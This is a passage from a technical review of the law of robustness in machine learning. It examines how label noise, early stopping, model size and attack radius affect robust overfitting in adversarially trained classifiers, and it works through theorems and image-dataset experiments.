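where zᵢ is the noise in label i. A model that matches g exactly and stops at σ² has no correlation with the noise. If a small model can't get a² below 0.10, then at a training error of 0.36 its outputs have a correlation of at least 0.05 with the noise. The rest of the law's proof uses only this correlation, so the lower bound on L still applies to this model, with ε + a² in place of ε. To escape the bound, the trainer would have to stop at an error of about 0.46.

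The law for classifiers by von Berg and colleagues includes this dependence on the model, because ε is how far the training error falls below R*, the lowest error rate that the chosen set of classifiers can reach. With a tenth of the labels flipped, a set that contains a perfect classifier has R* = 0.10. If the best classifier in a smaller set gets 5% of the true labels wrong, it disagrees with 14% of the recorded labels, so R* = 0.14. At a training error of 0.10, a classifier from the larger set has ε = 0, but one from the smaller set has ε = 0.04, so the law may apply to it. A fair comparison between a small and a large network therefore can't stop both at the same training error. Choosing each checkpoint by its error on held-out data, as Rice and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

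### Three ranges of model size

The effect of stopping depends on the model's size. A model with far fewer than nε² parameters cannot fit below the noise level by ε, however steep it is. Wu and colleagues proved this in the first version of their paper. For a function fixed in advance, each product of noise and output has mean zero and an absolute value of at most 2. Fitting below the noise level by ε requires the average of n such products to reach ε/4, and the probability of this is at most about exp(−constant × nε²), whether or not the function is smooth. Counting the candidate functions as in the law's proof then shows that the number of parameters p must be at least of order nε², up to a logarithmic factor. The argument requires bounded parameters but not isoperimetry.

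Peter restated the result with explicit constants. With probability at least 1 − 3·exp(−nε²/2048), a fit ε below the noise level requires Q to exceed nε²/1024, where Q is the number of parameters times a logarithm plus a small term. For n = 60,000 pictures and full interpolation, that threshold is only 7.6, so these constants, like those of the law itself, are too weak for direct use.

With more parameters than this but fewer than about (ε/σ)²·nd, a model may be able to fit the noise, but only with an L above 1. Above that size, smooth fits may exist, and for random points on a sphere the bump construction by Bubeck and Sellke provides one. For the careless annotator and 60,000 pictures, the boundaries are as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms:

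| | Trained to zero error (ε = 0.36) | Stopped at 0.30 (ε = 0.06) |
|---|---|---|
| No fit exists below | 7,800 parameters | 220 parameters |
| Every fit has L above 1 below | 17 million parameters | 470,000 parameters |

Stopping earlier moves both boundaries down by the same factor of 36. It matters most for models between the two boundaries in the middle column. For example, a network with a million parameters must have an L of at least 4.1 if it trains to zero error, but only 0.7 if it stops at 0.30. A network with a few thousand parameters can't reach zero error, so its size already limits how much noise it can memorize. For a network with 100 million parameters, the law permits a smooth fit even at zero error. Stopping might still help such a network, because training may not find the smooth fit. In the random-features model that Bombari and colleagues analysed, it never does.

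The upper boundary depends on the dimension of the data, which is uncertain for real images. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates that put the effective dimension of MNIST slightly above 10. If the law can use that number instead of the pixel count, 784, the boundary for training to zero error falls from 17 million parameters to a little over 200,000. Most networks in use would then be above it, and the law would give no reason to stop training them early.

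### Memorized noise opens a gap even in a smooth model

The law connects the training error to L, whereas experiments on robust overfitting measure the robust error on new data. Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between these quantities an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple inequality between them that applies to models of any size.

Consider a model with Lipschitz constant L and an attacker who may move each input by a distance of at most ρ. The attack changes the model's output by at most Lρ, so the distance between output and label grows by at most Lρ on each training example. Squaring and averaging over the training set gives

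robust training loss ≤ (√(clean training loss) + Lρ)².

On new data the robust loss is at least as large as the clean loss, and the clean loss is at least σ², since no predictor can do better. Subtracting the two bounds gives

robust test loss − robust training loss ≥ σ² − (√(clean training loss) + Lρ)².

Take L = 1 and ρ = 0.03 in the careless annotator example. If the model fits every label, the gap is at least 0.36 − 0.03², or about 0.36. If training stops at a training error of 0.30, the gap is at least 0.36 − (0.548 + 0.03)², or about 0.03. At a training error of 0.36, the right-hand side is negative, so the inequality no longer implies a gap.

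The inequality does not include the number of parameters, so a model with far more than nd parameters still has this gap if it fits the noise. A smaller L makes the guaranteed gap larger, because a smooth model that fits the labels at the training points also fits them nearby, which keeps its robust training loss low.

A larger gap, however, does not mean a worse test error. Suppose two models each have a robust test loss of 0.40, but one stopped training at a robust training loss of 0.33 and the other at 0.001. Their gaps are 0.07 and 0.399, yet they do equally well against an attacker on new data. The proof uses only the fact that the test loss is at least σ², which holds throughout training. The inequality therefore does not explain robust overfitting, since it would hold even if the robust test error stayed flat or fell.

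More and colleagues also used the gap to derive a lower bound on L. Across all smooth functions, this bound is of order n^(1/d), the same order Wu and colleagues found for arbitrary inputs.

### Whether gradient descent learns the signal first

Stopping at the noise level is useful only if the model has learned g by then. A model can also reach a training error of 0.36 by learning only part of g and memorizing some of the noise. Which happens depends on the order in which the model learns g and fits the noise, which the law does not cover.

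Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) proved in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* that, under certain conditions, a network learns the true labels before it fits the wrong ones. ("Robust" in the title refers to wrong labels, not adversarial examples.) They assume that the inputs lie on the unit sphere in K clusters of roughly equal size, and that all the points in a cluster are within a small distance r of its centre and have the same true label. Some of the recorded labels in each cluster are wrong, up to a quarter of them if the true labels are −1 and +1. The network has one hidden layer with a smooth activation function, and gradient descent on the squared error trains only the first-layer weights. If the network is wide enough and r is small enough, then after at most order K steps (for well-separated clusters) the network gives the true label for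 every input within r of a centre, including the training examples whose recorded labels are wrong.

The proof uses the derivatives of each output with respect to each weight. These form a matrix, the Jacobian, with one row per training example. When the data form K clusters, the rows within a cluster are nearly equal, so the Jacobian has only about K large singular values. The true labels are constant within each cluster, so they lie along the directions with large singular values, while most of the noise varies from example to example and lies along the other directions. Gradient descent reduces the error along each direction at a rate proportional to the square of its singular value, so a direction with a tenth of the largest singular value takes about a hundred times as many steps.

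In the example of the careless annotator, with one tight cluster of cats and one of dogs, the network would first learn the average label of each cluster, 0.8 and −0.8. To then fit a flipped label, it has to separate that picture from its neighbours. Li and colleagues proved that to fit labels that differ by δ on two inputs a distance r apart, the weights must move at least on the order of δ/r from their starting values. The network's slope between those inputs must also be at least δ/r, so in this setting the network becomes steep in the late phase of training, when it fits the flipped labels.

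Their experiments agree with the theory. They trained a four-layer network with 4.8 million parameters on 50,000 MNIST images and replaced up to half of the labels with random ones. After 200 passes through the data, the network had fitted nearly all the wrong labels. When they stopped it after a few iterations, it gave the true label for almost every training image, even with half of the labels replaced. They also computed the Jacobian of a network with 270,000 parameters on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and automobiles. Only 10 to 20 of the Jacobian's singular values exceeded a tenth of the largest.

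The width that the theorem requires is a problem for the strong reading. The number of neurons must be at least K² times a constant, and up to K⁴ if the cluster centres point in similar directions. This minimum does not depend on n, so for two clusters the theorem might cover a small network. For the 10,000 clusters in the earlier example, K² is 100 million neurons. With 784 weights each, they have 78 billion parameters, while nd is 47 million. The theorem therefore supports early stopping in small networks only when the target is simple.

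The theorem is also about ordinary training, and its proof does not cover adversarial training, which changes the inputs at every step. The theorem does guarantee correct predictions for perturbed inputs within r of a centre, but r must be smaller than a constant times 1/K², and attackers may well use larger perturbations.

### Theorems in which fitting the noise does no harm

For some kinds of data, adversarial training can fit every wrong label without losing robustness on new data, so there is no need to stop early. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) argues this for linear classifiers, and *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and Arora, 2024) proves it for networks with one hidden layer.

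Both papers assume two overlapping clusters. Each input is x = yμ + ξ, where y is the true label, −1 or +1, μ is a fixed vector that points from one class toward the other, and ξ is random noise with independent coordinates. A small share β of the labels is wrong. The dimension must be at least of order n² log n and at least a constant times n‖μ‖². The attack radius ρ must be small compared with the separation between the classes.

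Under these assumptions and some technical ones, Wang and colleagues show that adversarial training drives the robust training loss to zero. For Euclidean attacks with ρ/‖μ‖ at most (‖μ‖/C)·√(n/d), the robust error on new data is then at most

β + 2·exp( −cλ‖μ‖² · ( (‖μ‖/C)·√(n/d) − ρ/‖μ‖ )² ),

where c and C are constants and λ describes how concentrated ξ is. If n‖μ‖⁴ is much larger than d and the attack is weak enough, the second term nearly vanishes. What remains is β, the share of new labels that are themselves wrong, and no classifier can do better than that.

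These results are compatible with the law of robustness, even though a linear classifier has only p = d parameters, because they assume a small attack radius. If one rescales the inputs to a length of about 1, the law requires a linear classifier that interpolates the noisy labels to have an L of order √n. The assumptions limit the attack radius to about ‖μ‖, which after the same rescaling is at most of order 1/√n. Over that distance, a slope of √n changes the output by at most a constant, so the attack is too small to exploit the classifier's steepness. With 60,000 examples, 1/√n is about 0.004, or 0.4% of the length of an input.

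Because the dimension is high, random inputs also lie so far apart that an attacker who can move a new input by 0.004 can't bring it near a memorized training example with a wrong label. Images of the same class may be much closer together. Image datasets also fall far short of the condition that d exceeds n², which with 784 pixels would allow at most 28 training examples, ignoring constants. Wang and colleagues mention medical data, such as brain scans or DNA sequences from a few patients, as cases with many more dimensions than examples.

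In their main experiment, they trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons on 100 examples, a tenth of them with flipped labels, in 500 to 1,500 dimensions. The robust training loss went to zero, while the robust test error settled at about 0.1, the share of flipped labels. These dimensions are well below n² = 10,000, so the effect also occurs outside the theorem's conditions. However, the network was very large for its data. In 1,000 dimensions it had a million first-layer weights, ten times nd, and the law permits a smooth fit at that size. The experiment therefore does not show that a small network could memorize the noise as harmlessly.

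Wang and colleagues dispute the earlier result for linear classifiers, objecting that Chen and colleagues never show that their classifier reaches a small robust training error. Without that, there may be no overfitting to call benign. Both groups acknowledge that Rice and colleagues observed harmful overfitting on real images. Wang and colleagues see no contradiction, because their own theorem assumes a particular distribution and a bounded attack radius. They also cite two empirical studies in which adversarial training with a small radius did not overfit.

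## Theory of robust learning when labels carry no noise

If each input determines its label, the noise level σ² is 0, and stopping at the noise level means fitting the training set perfectly. No model can have a training error below 0, so the law of robustness sets no lower limit on L. The inequality of More and colleagues no longer implies a gap between training and test loss either. Several theorems nevertheless show that robust overfitting and the need for very large models can each persist without label noise, so noisy labels can't be the only cause of either.

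### Robust overfitting in a linear model

Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) proved in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* that a linear model can overfit in this way. Each input x has d independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and its label is y = ⟨θ*, x⟩ for a fixed vector θ* of length 1. The model learns weights θ by ridge regression, which minimizes the squared training error plus a penalty λ‖θ‖². When d exceeds the number of training examples n and λ shrinks to zero, the solution approaches the shortest θ that fits every label. Gradient descent reaches the same solution without a penalty if it starts from zero. A positive λ has much the same effect as stopping gradient descent early.

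The attacker may move an input by a distance of up to ρ, but only perpendicular to θ*, so the true label never changes. Let b be the length of the part of θ that is perpendicular to θ*, and let e be the length of θ* − θ. The attack can shift the output by ρb in whichever direction makes the error worse. The average squared error under attack, called the robust risk, is therefore

e² + 2ρ√(2/π)·e·b + ρ²b²,

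where e² is the clean risk. Donhauser and colleagues derived the values of e and b for large n and d, and simulations with 1,000 examples closely matched them. For d = 4n and ρ = 0.4, their formulas give these results:

| | Fits every label (λ → 0) | Best penalty for robust risk (λ ≈ 3.6) | Always predicts 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight along θ* (ideally 1) | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Perpendicular weight b (ideally 0) | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0 |
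| Training error | 0 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Clean risk | 0.75 | 0.82 | 1 |
| Robust risk | 1.02 | 0.96 | 1 |

With four times as many unknowns as examples, the interpolating model recovers only a quarter of θ* and also learns weights perpendicular to it. It is still the best of the three on clean inputs. Under attack, the perpendicular weights add more error, so shrinking them helps even though the model then learns less of θ*.

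The best model in this example has a training error of 0.21, although the noise level is 0. A trainer who followed Bubeck and Sellke's rule would choose the interpolating model, which does worse under attack than a model that always predicts 0. Choosing λ or the stopping time by robust error on held-out data, as Rice and colleagues did, would avoid this. The benefit is modest, though. For d = 8n, the best penalty only lowers the robust risk from the interpolating model's 1.09 to about 1, which is the risk of always predicting 0.

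The Lipschitz constant L does not explain these results. For a linear model, L is the length of θ, which is 0.50 for the interpolating model and 0.25 for the penalized one. The true function has a larger L, 1, but a robust risk of 0, because all of its slope lies in the one direction the attacker can't use.

The regression models were trained on clean inputs. To study adversarial training, Donhauser and colleagues used classification. The label is the sign of the input's first coordinate, and the attacker may change every coordinate by up to 0.1. In simulations with 1,000 examples and 8,000 coordinates, the classifier kept getting worse on new data after it classified every attacked training example correctly. Adding a penalty or stopping early lowered both the clean and robust errors.

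The robust error was about the same when the attacker could not change the first coordinate, which suggests that the error did not come from noise introduced by the attack. The attack could have introduced noise because a shift of 0.1 carries about 8% of the inputs across the true boundary. Donhauser and colleagues also derived formulas for large n and d that show the benefit of a penalty in both cases. They left a proof for early stopping to future work.

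They conjecture that long training spreads the weights over too many coordinates. An attacker who does not change the first coordinate can lower a classifier's score by 0.1 times the sum of the absolute values of the other weights. Long training maximizes the smallest margin on the training set. In high dimension the examples are nearly perpendicular to one another, so raising each one's margin requires some weight specific to that example. A heavily penalized model instead maximizes something close to the average margin, which it can do with fewer large weights.

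This account fits another of their findings, that flipping some training labels can lower the robust error of an unpenalized classifier. With enough wrong labels, no classifier can fit all the attacked examples, so training never reaches the harmful solution. A well-chosen penalty on the same data still worked better.

The effect also depends on the kind of attack. Under Euclidean attacks, which use the same distance as the law of robustness, a penalty gave adversarially trained classifiers almost no benefit. To test the effect on real images, Donhauser and colleagues trained small networks to tell the digits 1 and 3 apart, after removing every image that some network had been slow to fit. The early-stopped networks were still more robust than the fully trained ones.

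### How adversarial training comes to memorize clean data

A linear model always has d weights, so it can't show what happens in networks of different sizes. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2023) analyses adversarial training in a two-layer convolutional network. Each input consists of several patches. One patch contains the signal, a fixed unit vector w* multiplied by α for one class and by −α for the other. The other patches contain Gaussian noise perpendicular to w*, like the background of a photograph. The labels are always correct. The attacker may change the signal patch along w* by slightly less than α, which nearly erases the signal but cannot reverse it.

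Li and Li proved that training goes through three phases:

1. The network's filters pick up the signal until the network classifies clean inputs correctly.
2. The signal part of the filters almost stops growing. The network already gets the clean inputs right, and the attacked ones contain too little signal to learn from.
3. The filters memorize the noise patches of the individual training examples, which lets the network classify those examples correctly even under attack.

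At the end of training, the clean test error and the robust training error are both close to zero, but the robust test error is at least about one half because the memorized backgrounds don't help on new inputs.

A network with a single filter pointing along w* would ignore every noise patch and classify correctly under any permitted attack, and it would need only as many parameters as one patch has coordinates. The theorem concerns a much wider network that could represent this solution, but training does not reach it, so a lack of parameters is not the cause of the failure.

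Stopping before the third phase would prevent the memorization, but it might not make the network much more robust, because the signal part of the filters has already reached its final order of magnitude by then. The theorem gives the robust test error only for the final network, so it explains why a large gap opens between training and test error, but not why the robust test error would first fall and then rise.

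Li and Li also simulated the model with 20 training examples. The trained network classified 98.5% of new clean inputs correctly. Under attack, it classified 100% of the training examples correctly but only 17.5% of new inputs. The attack radius was equal to α, so the attacker could erase the signal, and no classifier could have got more than 50% of new inputs right under attack.

### Parameters needed to fit attacked training data

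Some lower bounds on network size do not involve label noise. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, considered classes of models that can robustly fit any n training examples. This means that for every set of n inputs more than 2ρ apart, and every way of labelling them −1 or +1, the class contains a model that gives the right label everywhere within ρ of each input. They prove in Theorem 6.1 that such a class has a VC dimension of at least order nd. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. For ordinary fitting, a VC dimension of order n log n is enough.

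The VC dimension of a network with H layers and p parameters is at most of order H·p·log p. If the number of layers is fixed, p must therefore be at least of order nd, up to a logarithmic factor, as in the law of robustness. Bubeck and Sellke describe the theorem as a restricted version of their law for models with a constant L.

A very deep network can have a VC dimension close to p², so for unrestricted depth the theorem gives a lower bound of only about √(nd) parameters, which for MNIST is 6,900 instead of 47 million. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, proved this weaker bound and showed that about nd parameters, times a logarithm, are enough if the attack radius is less than a quarter of the distance between the classes. According to *The Cost of Robustness* (2025), the necessary number rises with the ratio of the attack radius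 to that distance. When the ratio is small, robust fitting takes no more parameters than ordinary fitting, which very deep networks can do with about √n parameters, or 245 for MNIST, up to logarithms.

The theorem by Gao and colleagues applies only to models that classify every attacked training example correctly. It therefore doesn't cover a model whose training stops before that point, though such a model isn't necessarily robust on new data. The theorem also requires the model class to fit every possible labelling, including random labels, which a model can only memorize. A much smaller network might be enough for the actual labels of a set of photographs, because those labels depend on what the pictures show.

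### Parameters needed for robustness on new data

A classifier can need far more parameters to be robust on new inputs than to fit its training data robustly, even when the two classes are easy to separate. Li, Jin and colleagues proved this using a grid of points on a flat surface that cuts the input space in half. They gave each point an arbitrary label, then moved the points labelled +1 slightly above the surface and the others slightly below it.

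A linear classifier classifies all of these points correctly by checking which side they are on. But an attacker can push every point back onto the surface, where its side no longer indicates its label. A robust classifier must therefore encode the label of each grid point. With a spacing of 0.1 in 784 dimensions, the grid has about 10^783 points. Li, Jin and colleagues proved that for some labelling, every ReLU network with fewer than about 10^130 parameters (ignoring constants) has a robust test error above some fixed positive level.

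This bound applies to every function that a network of a given size can represent, whatever its training error, so early stopping cannot avoid it. But the bound does not show that large networks are better than small ones at any realistic size, since a network with 47 million parameters has no more chance of succeeding here than one with 60,000. More parameters would not be enough either, because a training set of 60,000 examples gives the labels of at most 60,000 grid points. Even an infinitely large network would have to guess the labels of the other points under attack.

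The bound depends on a labelling in which neighbouring points have unrelated labels, and there is little reason to expect photographs to be labelled this way. Li, Jin and colleagues acknowledge that real data may have helpful structure, and leave open which assumptions would make networks of moderate size sufficient. They still conjecture that the poor robust test accuracy seen in practice is caused by limits on what networks can represent, not by the training algorithms, but their theorem does not establish this for images.

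They also studied data that vary in only k directions. The necessary size is then exponential in k instead of d, with a lower bound of order (2s·√(d/k))^(−k/2), where 2s is the distance between the classes. With k = 10 (roughly the estimate for MNIST), d = 784 and a distance of 0.1, the formula gives about 2 parameters, again ignoring constants, so the bound puts almost no constraint on model size for data like these.

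Li and Li use similar constructions to compare three kinds of classifier. They assume that a network of moderate size classifies clean inputs well but is not robust. Adding about nd parameters is enough to make it robust on the whole training set. If an input lies within ρ of a training example, the enlarged network outputs that example's label. Otherwise, it outputs the original network's prediction. Measuring the distance to each training example takes about d parameters. The enlarged network is no more robust than the original on new inputs, and making it robust there takes exponentially many parameters in the worst case.

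A network that meets the law's parameter requirement can thus have perfect robust accuracy on the training set with no improvement on new data. Li and Li also trained networks of different widths on CIFAR-10, and robust training accuracy rose from 64% to 99.6% as the width increased tenfold. The gap between robust training and test accuracy remained large at first and narrowed gradually in the largest networks.

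### The conjectured law without noise

Bubeck and Sellke believe that versions of their law might hold without noise, but that proving them would require going "beyond representational power" to study how learning algorithms behave. In Li and Li's example, a single filter is a small model that is both accurate and robust, so counting functions cannot prove that a larger model is necessary. Anyone proving a lower bound on size would have to explain why training fails to find that filter.

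Two papers on ordinary training prove results of roughly this kind. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied two-layer ReLU networks trained on n nearly perpendicular inputs, where n is at most of order d. For such data there is a robust network, whose prediction changes only if an attacker moves an input by a constant fraction of its length. Like the bump construction of Bubeck and Sellke, this network responds to each example separately and needs about nd parameters.

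Vardi and colleagues showed, however, that training can lead to a non-robust network. They analysed gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the logistic loss. If gradient flow fits all the labels, it converges to a network whose predictions on the n training inputs can be changed by a perturbation only about 1/√n as long as the input, ignoring constants. To build this perturbation, an attacker takes a small step along each training input, toward those with the opposite label and away from those with the same label. The effects of these steps on the output add up, but the steps are nearly perpendicular, so their combined length grows only in proportion to √n.

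This result covers small datasets and attacks on the training inputs. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended it to new inputs and training sets of any size above a minimum. The data form well-separated clusters whose inputs all share a label. Gradient flow again converges to a network that predicts clean inputs well, but an attacker can change its predictions with perturbations much smaller than the distance between clusters. More robust networks exist for these data too.

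Both results hold for networks of any width, so they lack the tradeoff between smoothness and size in the law of robustness. In these settings, adding neurons does not improve robustness, much as in the random-features model that Bombari and colleagues analysed. Both theorems also describe the end point of ordinary training, so they do not show whether a network that was stopped early or trained adversarially would do better.

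No noise-free law that includes network size seems to exist yet. The extensions that Peter listed in November 2026 concern other input distributions and model classes, and Shmalo's result on two-layer networks also assumes noisy labels. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) raises the broader question of whether any method that fits the training data exactly, or nearly so, can be provably robust on new inputs. Earlier negative results concern particular interpolating methods, so they leave open whether a different one could succeed.

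## Experiments on how long to train

The theorems on training time cover simplified networks and data, so the evidence about photographs comes from experiments. Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which Rice and colleagues trained more than 75 networks and recorded the robust test error after every epoch (one pass through the training data).

### Robust overfitting on four image datasets

Rice and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes), SVHN (photographs of digits on house numbers) and ImageNet (a far larger collection in 1,000 classes). On the first three datasets, their PGD attack took 10 steps and could change either each pixel value by up to 8/255 or the whole image by a Euclidean distance of up to 128/255, about 0.5.

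Most of the networks were ResNet-18s, which are convolutional networks with 18 layers. The main results for pixel-limited attacks on CIFAR-10 come from a larger Wide ResNet. Training lasted 200 epochs. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, started at 0.1 (0.01 for SVHN) and was divided by ten after 100 epochs and again after 150. The ImageNet experiments continued training networks that other researchers had already trained adversarially.

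The table gives errors in percent at the best checkpoint, chosen by robust test error, and averaged over the last five epochs ("final").

| Dataset and attack radius | Robust error, best | Robust error, final | Clean error, best | Clean error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 per pixel | 39.0 | 45.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| SVHN, Euclidean 0.5 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 43.2 | 51.4 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
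| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 11.3 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 71.9 | 78.6 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-100, Euclidean 0.5 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 39.9 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 62.7 | 85.5 | 37.0 | 50.5 |
| ImageNet, Euclidean 3 | 63.0 | 94.8 | 40.1 | 63.2 |

Robust error rose in all eight cases. In five of them, clean error fell slightly over the same period, so someone tracking only clean error would have seen no reason to stop training. On CIFAR-10, the best checkpoint came shortly after the first drop in the learning rate. On SVHN, robust error started rising before the learning rate first dropped.

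The law of robustness concerns Euclidean distance, and Euclidean attacks produced a much smaller rise than pixel-limited attacks did: 1.2 versus 6.6 points on SVHN, and 2.7 versus 8.2 points on CIFAR-10. Donhauser and colleagues found a similar difference in their linear classifiers.

The increases in robust error on ImageNet are the largest but also the least certain, because the error fluctuated widely from epoch to epoch. For the pixel-limited attack, its standard deviation over the last five epochs was about 9 points. The error of the network for that attack also fell at first, from 66.4% to 62.7%, so its developers had released it before it reached its best point.

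Training against the one-step fast gradient sign method showed the same pattern. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255, the robust error rose from 53.7% to 59.8%. One-step training can also cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the one-step attack but not stronger ones. Running PGD on the training images can detect catastrophic overfitting but not robust overfitting, which doesn't show up on the training set.

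### How much of the progress in training methods was early stopping

At the time, researchers considered the TRADES method a substantial improvement on plain adversarial training. It trains on the clean loss plus a penalty for predictions that change under attack. Its developers reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. They describe training for 100 epochs, but their released code stops after 76, one epoch after the learning rate first drops.

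When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to convergence, its robust error rose from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 50.6% at the end. They then tested plain adversarial training with early stopping, using the same architecture and 20-step evaluation attack as the TRADES paper. Its robust error was 42.3%, slightly better than the published TRADES result. Under Rice and colleagues' own, somewhat stronger attack, the robust error was 43.2% for the plain method and 45.0% for TRADES. The apparent advantage of TRADES came from comparing a TRADES network that had been stopped early with a plain adversarially trained network that had trained for too long.

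An outside evaluation supports this. According to the notes in the paper's code repository, *robust overfitting*, AutoAttack's developers tested the released networks in April 2020 (AutoAttack is a standard combination of strong attacks). The early-stopped network from plain adversarial training ranked fifth among the CIFAR-10 defences they had tested, and first among those that used no extra data.

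### Learning-rate schedules

The best checkpoint came soon after a sudden drop in the learning rate, so the drop itself might have caused the overfitting. Rice and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with four smoother schedules: many small drops over 500 epochs, a linear decline, a cosine-shaped decline, and a cycle in which the rate rises and then falls. In most cases the robust error still rose after its minimum, though more gradually, and the minimum was always higher than with the sudden drop.

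With the cyclic schedule, the best checkpoint came near the end of training, so a carefully chosen length can make the final network about as good as the best checkpoint. In one-step training, a 50-epoch cycle ended with a robust error of 53.2%, close to the 53.7% at the best checkpoint of the 200-epoch run. With fewer epochs the network was worse, and with more it overfitted. Choosing the length therefore amounts to deciding when to stop before training starts.

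Adjusting the sudden drop in the learning rate helped only a little. The standard schedule gave a ResNet-18 a best robust error of 46.7%. Dropping the rate to 0.006 instead of 0.01 reduced this error to 46.0%, while starting at 0.5 instead of 0.1 raised it to 51.0%.

### Stopping on held-out images, and other remedies

Choosing a checkpoint by its test error uses information that a trainer would not have in practice, and it makes the result look a little too good. Rice and colleagues therefore held 1,000 images out of the CIFAR-10 training set and chose the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on those. The ResNet-18 they selected had a robust test error of 46.9%, against 46.7% for the best checkpoint in the same run, so the benefit of early stopping does not depend on looking at the test set. Researchers still use this procedure. For example, *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) bases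 early stopping on the result of a PGD attack on validation images.

They also tried several standard remedies for overfitting on the same network, tuning the strength of each for the best result. Cutout blanks out a random square of each training image, and mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. The robust test errors below, in percent, are from the published version of the study.

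| Method | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the absolute size of the weights | 48.6 | 53.0 |
| Penalty on the squared size of the weights | 46.4 | 55.2 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| Added unlabelled images | 40.2 | 47.1 |

When trained to the end, none of these methods beat the 46.9% from early stopping alone. Stronger penalties could remove the gap between training and test error, but only by raising both. Combining early stopping with a weight penalty, cutout or mixup improved on the 46.7% by at most 0.4 points, which is less than the sampling error alone (about 0.5 points with 10,000 test images).

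Adding unlabelled images was the only change that gave a clear improvement. An ordinary classifier labelled 500,000 extra images, which then made up half of every training batch. The robust error no longer rose steadily, but it varied by almost 10 points between epochs even after the training error had levelled off. Choosing a good checkpoint therefore still mattered, mainly to avoid the bad epochs.

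### Whether the best stopping point is the noise level

These experiments show that stopping early helps, but not that training should stop at the noise level. Rice and colleagues did not measure a Lipschitz constant, and they varied the width of a network for reasons other than testing Bubeck and Sellke's suggestion.

Their training logs do allow a rough comparison between the best stopping point and the noise level. In one CIFAR-10 run in *robust overfitting*, a ResNet-18's learning rate dropped to 0.006 after 100 epochs. The robust test error was lowest at epoch 105 and then rose until the run ended at epoch 149:

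| | Epoch 105 (best) | Epoch 149 (last) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training error | 14.0% | 5.2% |
| Robust training error | 41.9% | 33.0% |
| Clean test error | 18.6% | 17.0% |
| Robust test error | 46.0% | 49.9% |

Nobody knows the exact noise level of CIFAR-10, but at most about 4.8% of its labels are unpredictable from the images. The ordinarily trained network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean error of 4.8%, and the best possible predictor can't do worse than that.

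At the best checkpoint, the clean training error was 14.0%, about three times the 4.8% limit. A trainer who waited for it to fall to that limit would have continued past the end of the run, when the robust test error was already almost 4 points above its minimum. A trainer who applied the rule to the robust training error would have waited even longer, since that error was still 33.0% at the end.

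The training figures are averages over an epoch, during which the weights keep changing, and the code measures the clean error on each batch just after training on it. These details could shift the numbers somewhat, but they are very unlikely to lower 14% to below 5%.

Measured in cross-entropy, the noise level can't be much above 0.52, this network's lowest clean test loss. At the best checkpoint the clean training loss was 0.56, so training had not yet reached the noise level by this measure either.

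The best checkpoint thus seems to satisfy the weak reading of the claim, because its training error is above the noise level. But the last checkpoint's clean training error of 5.2% may also be above the noise level. If so, the law applies to neither network and can't explain why one is more robust than the other.

The network also can't have spent the last 44 epochs fitting only wrong labels. The robust training error fell by 8.9 points, which is about 4,450 of the 50,000 training images. At most about 2,400 images have labels that a good predictor would get wrong. Many of the images that the network newly learned to classify under attack must therefore have had predictable labels, at least before the attack. (The perturbations may create some label noise of their own.)

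The training error at the best stopping point varies between runs on the same data, but it should be about the same if the noise level determined that point. The table compares four ResNet-18 runs whose schedules differ from the standard one in a single setting.

| Change to the schedule | Best robust test error | Clean training error at that epoch | Robust training error at that epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
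| Learning rate drops to 0.008 | 46.1% | 13.6% | 41.6% |
| Learning rate drops to 0.006 | 46.0% | 14.0% | 41.9% |
| Drop comes after 60 epochs | 47.4% | 15.2% | 43.7% |
| Learning rate starts at 0.3 | 48.7% | 19.2% | 48.2% |

No single training-error threshold would have selected the best checkpoint in all four runs. Held-out images allow the stopping point to vary with the run, which is one reason to prefer them in practice.

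### The effect of the attack radius

Robust overfitting also depends on the size of the attack. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at radii of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255. Robust overfitting was fairly mild at 2/255 and more severe at the larger radii. The recorded labels were the same in every run, so label errors alone can't explain the difference. The result also fits Wang and colleagues' theorem that fitting wrong labels does no harm if the attack radius is small.

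*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved an upper bound on the gap between test and training loss in adversarial training. The bound's main term is proportional to the number of training steps, increases with the attack radius, and does not shrink as the training set grows. This is compatible with the experiments, but an upper bound does not show that the gap gets that large. The bound keeps a similar term when the radius is zero, so it doesn't explain why ordinary training rarely has the same problem.

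### Small training sets

With very little data, early stopping may not be enough to make adversarial training worthwhile. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, showed that adversarial training can give a higher robust error than ordinary training. They studied attacks that hide part of the information about the object, such as a 2-by-2-pixel black square, a change in a bird's lighting, or motion blur.

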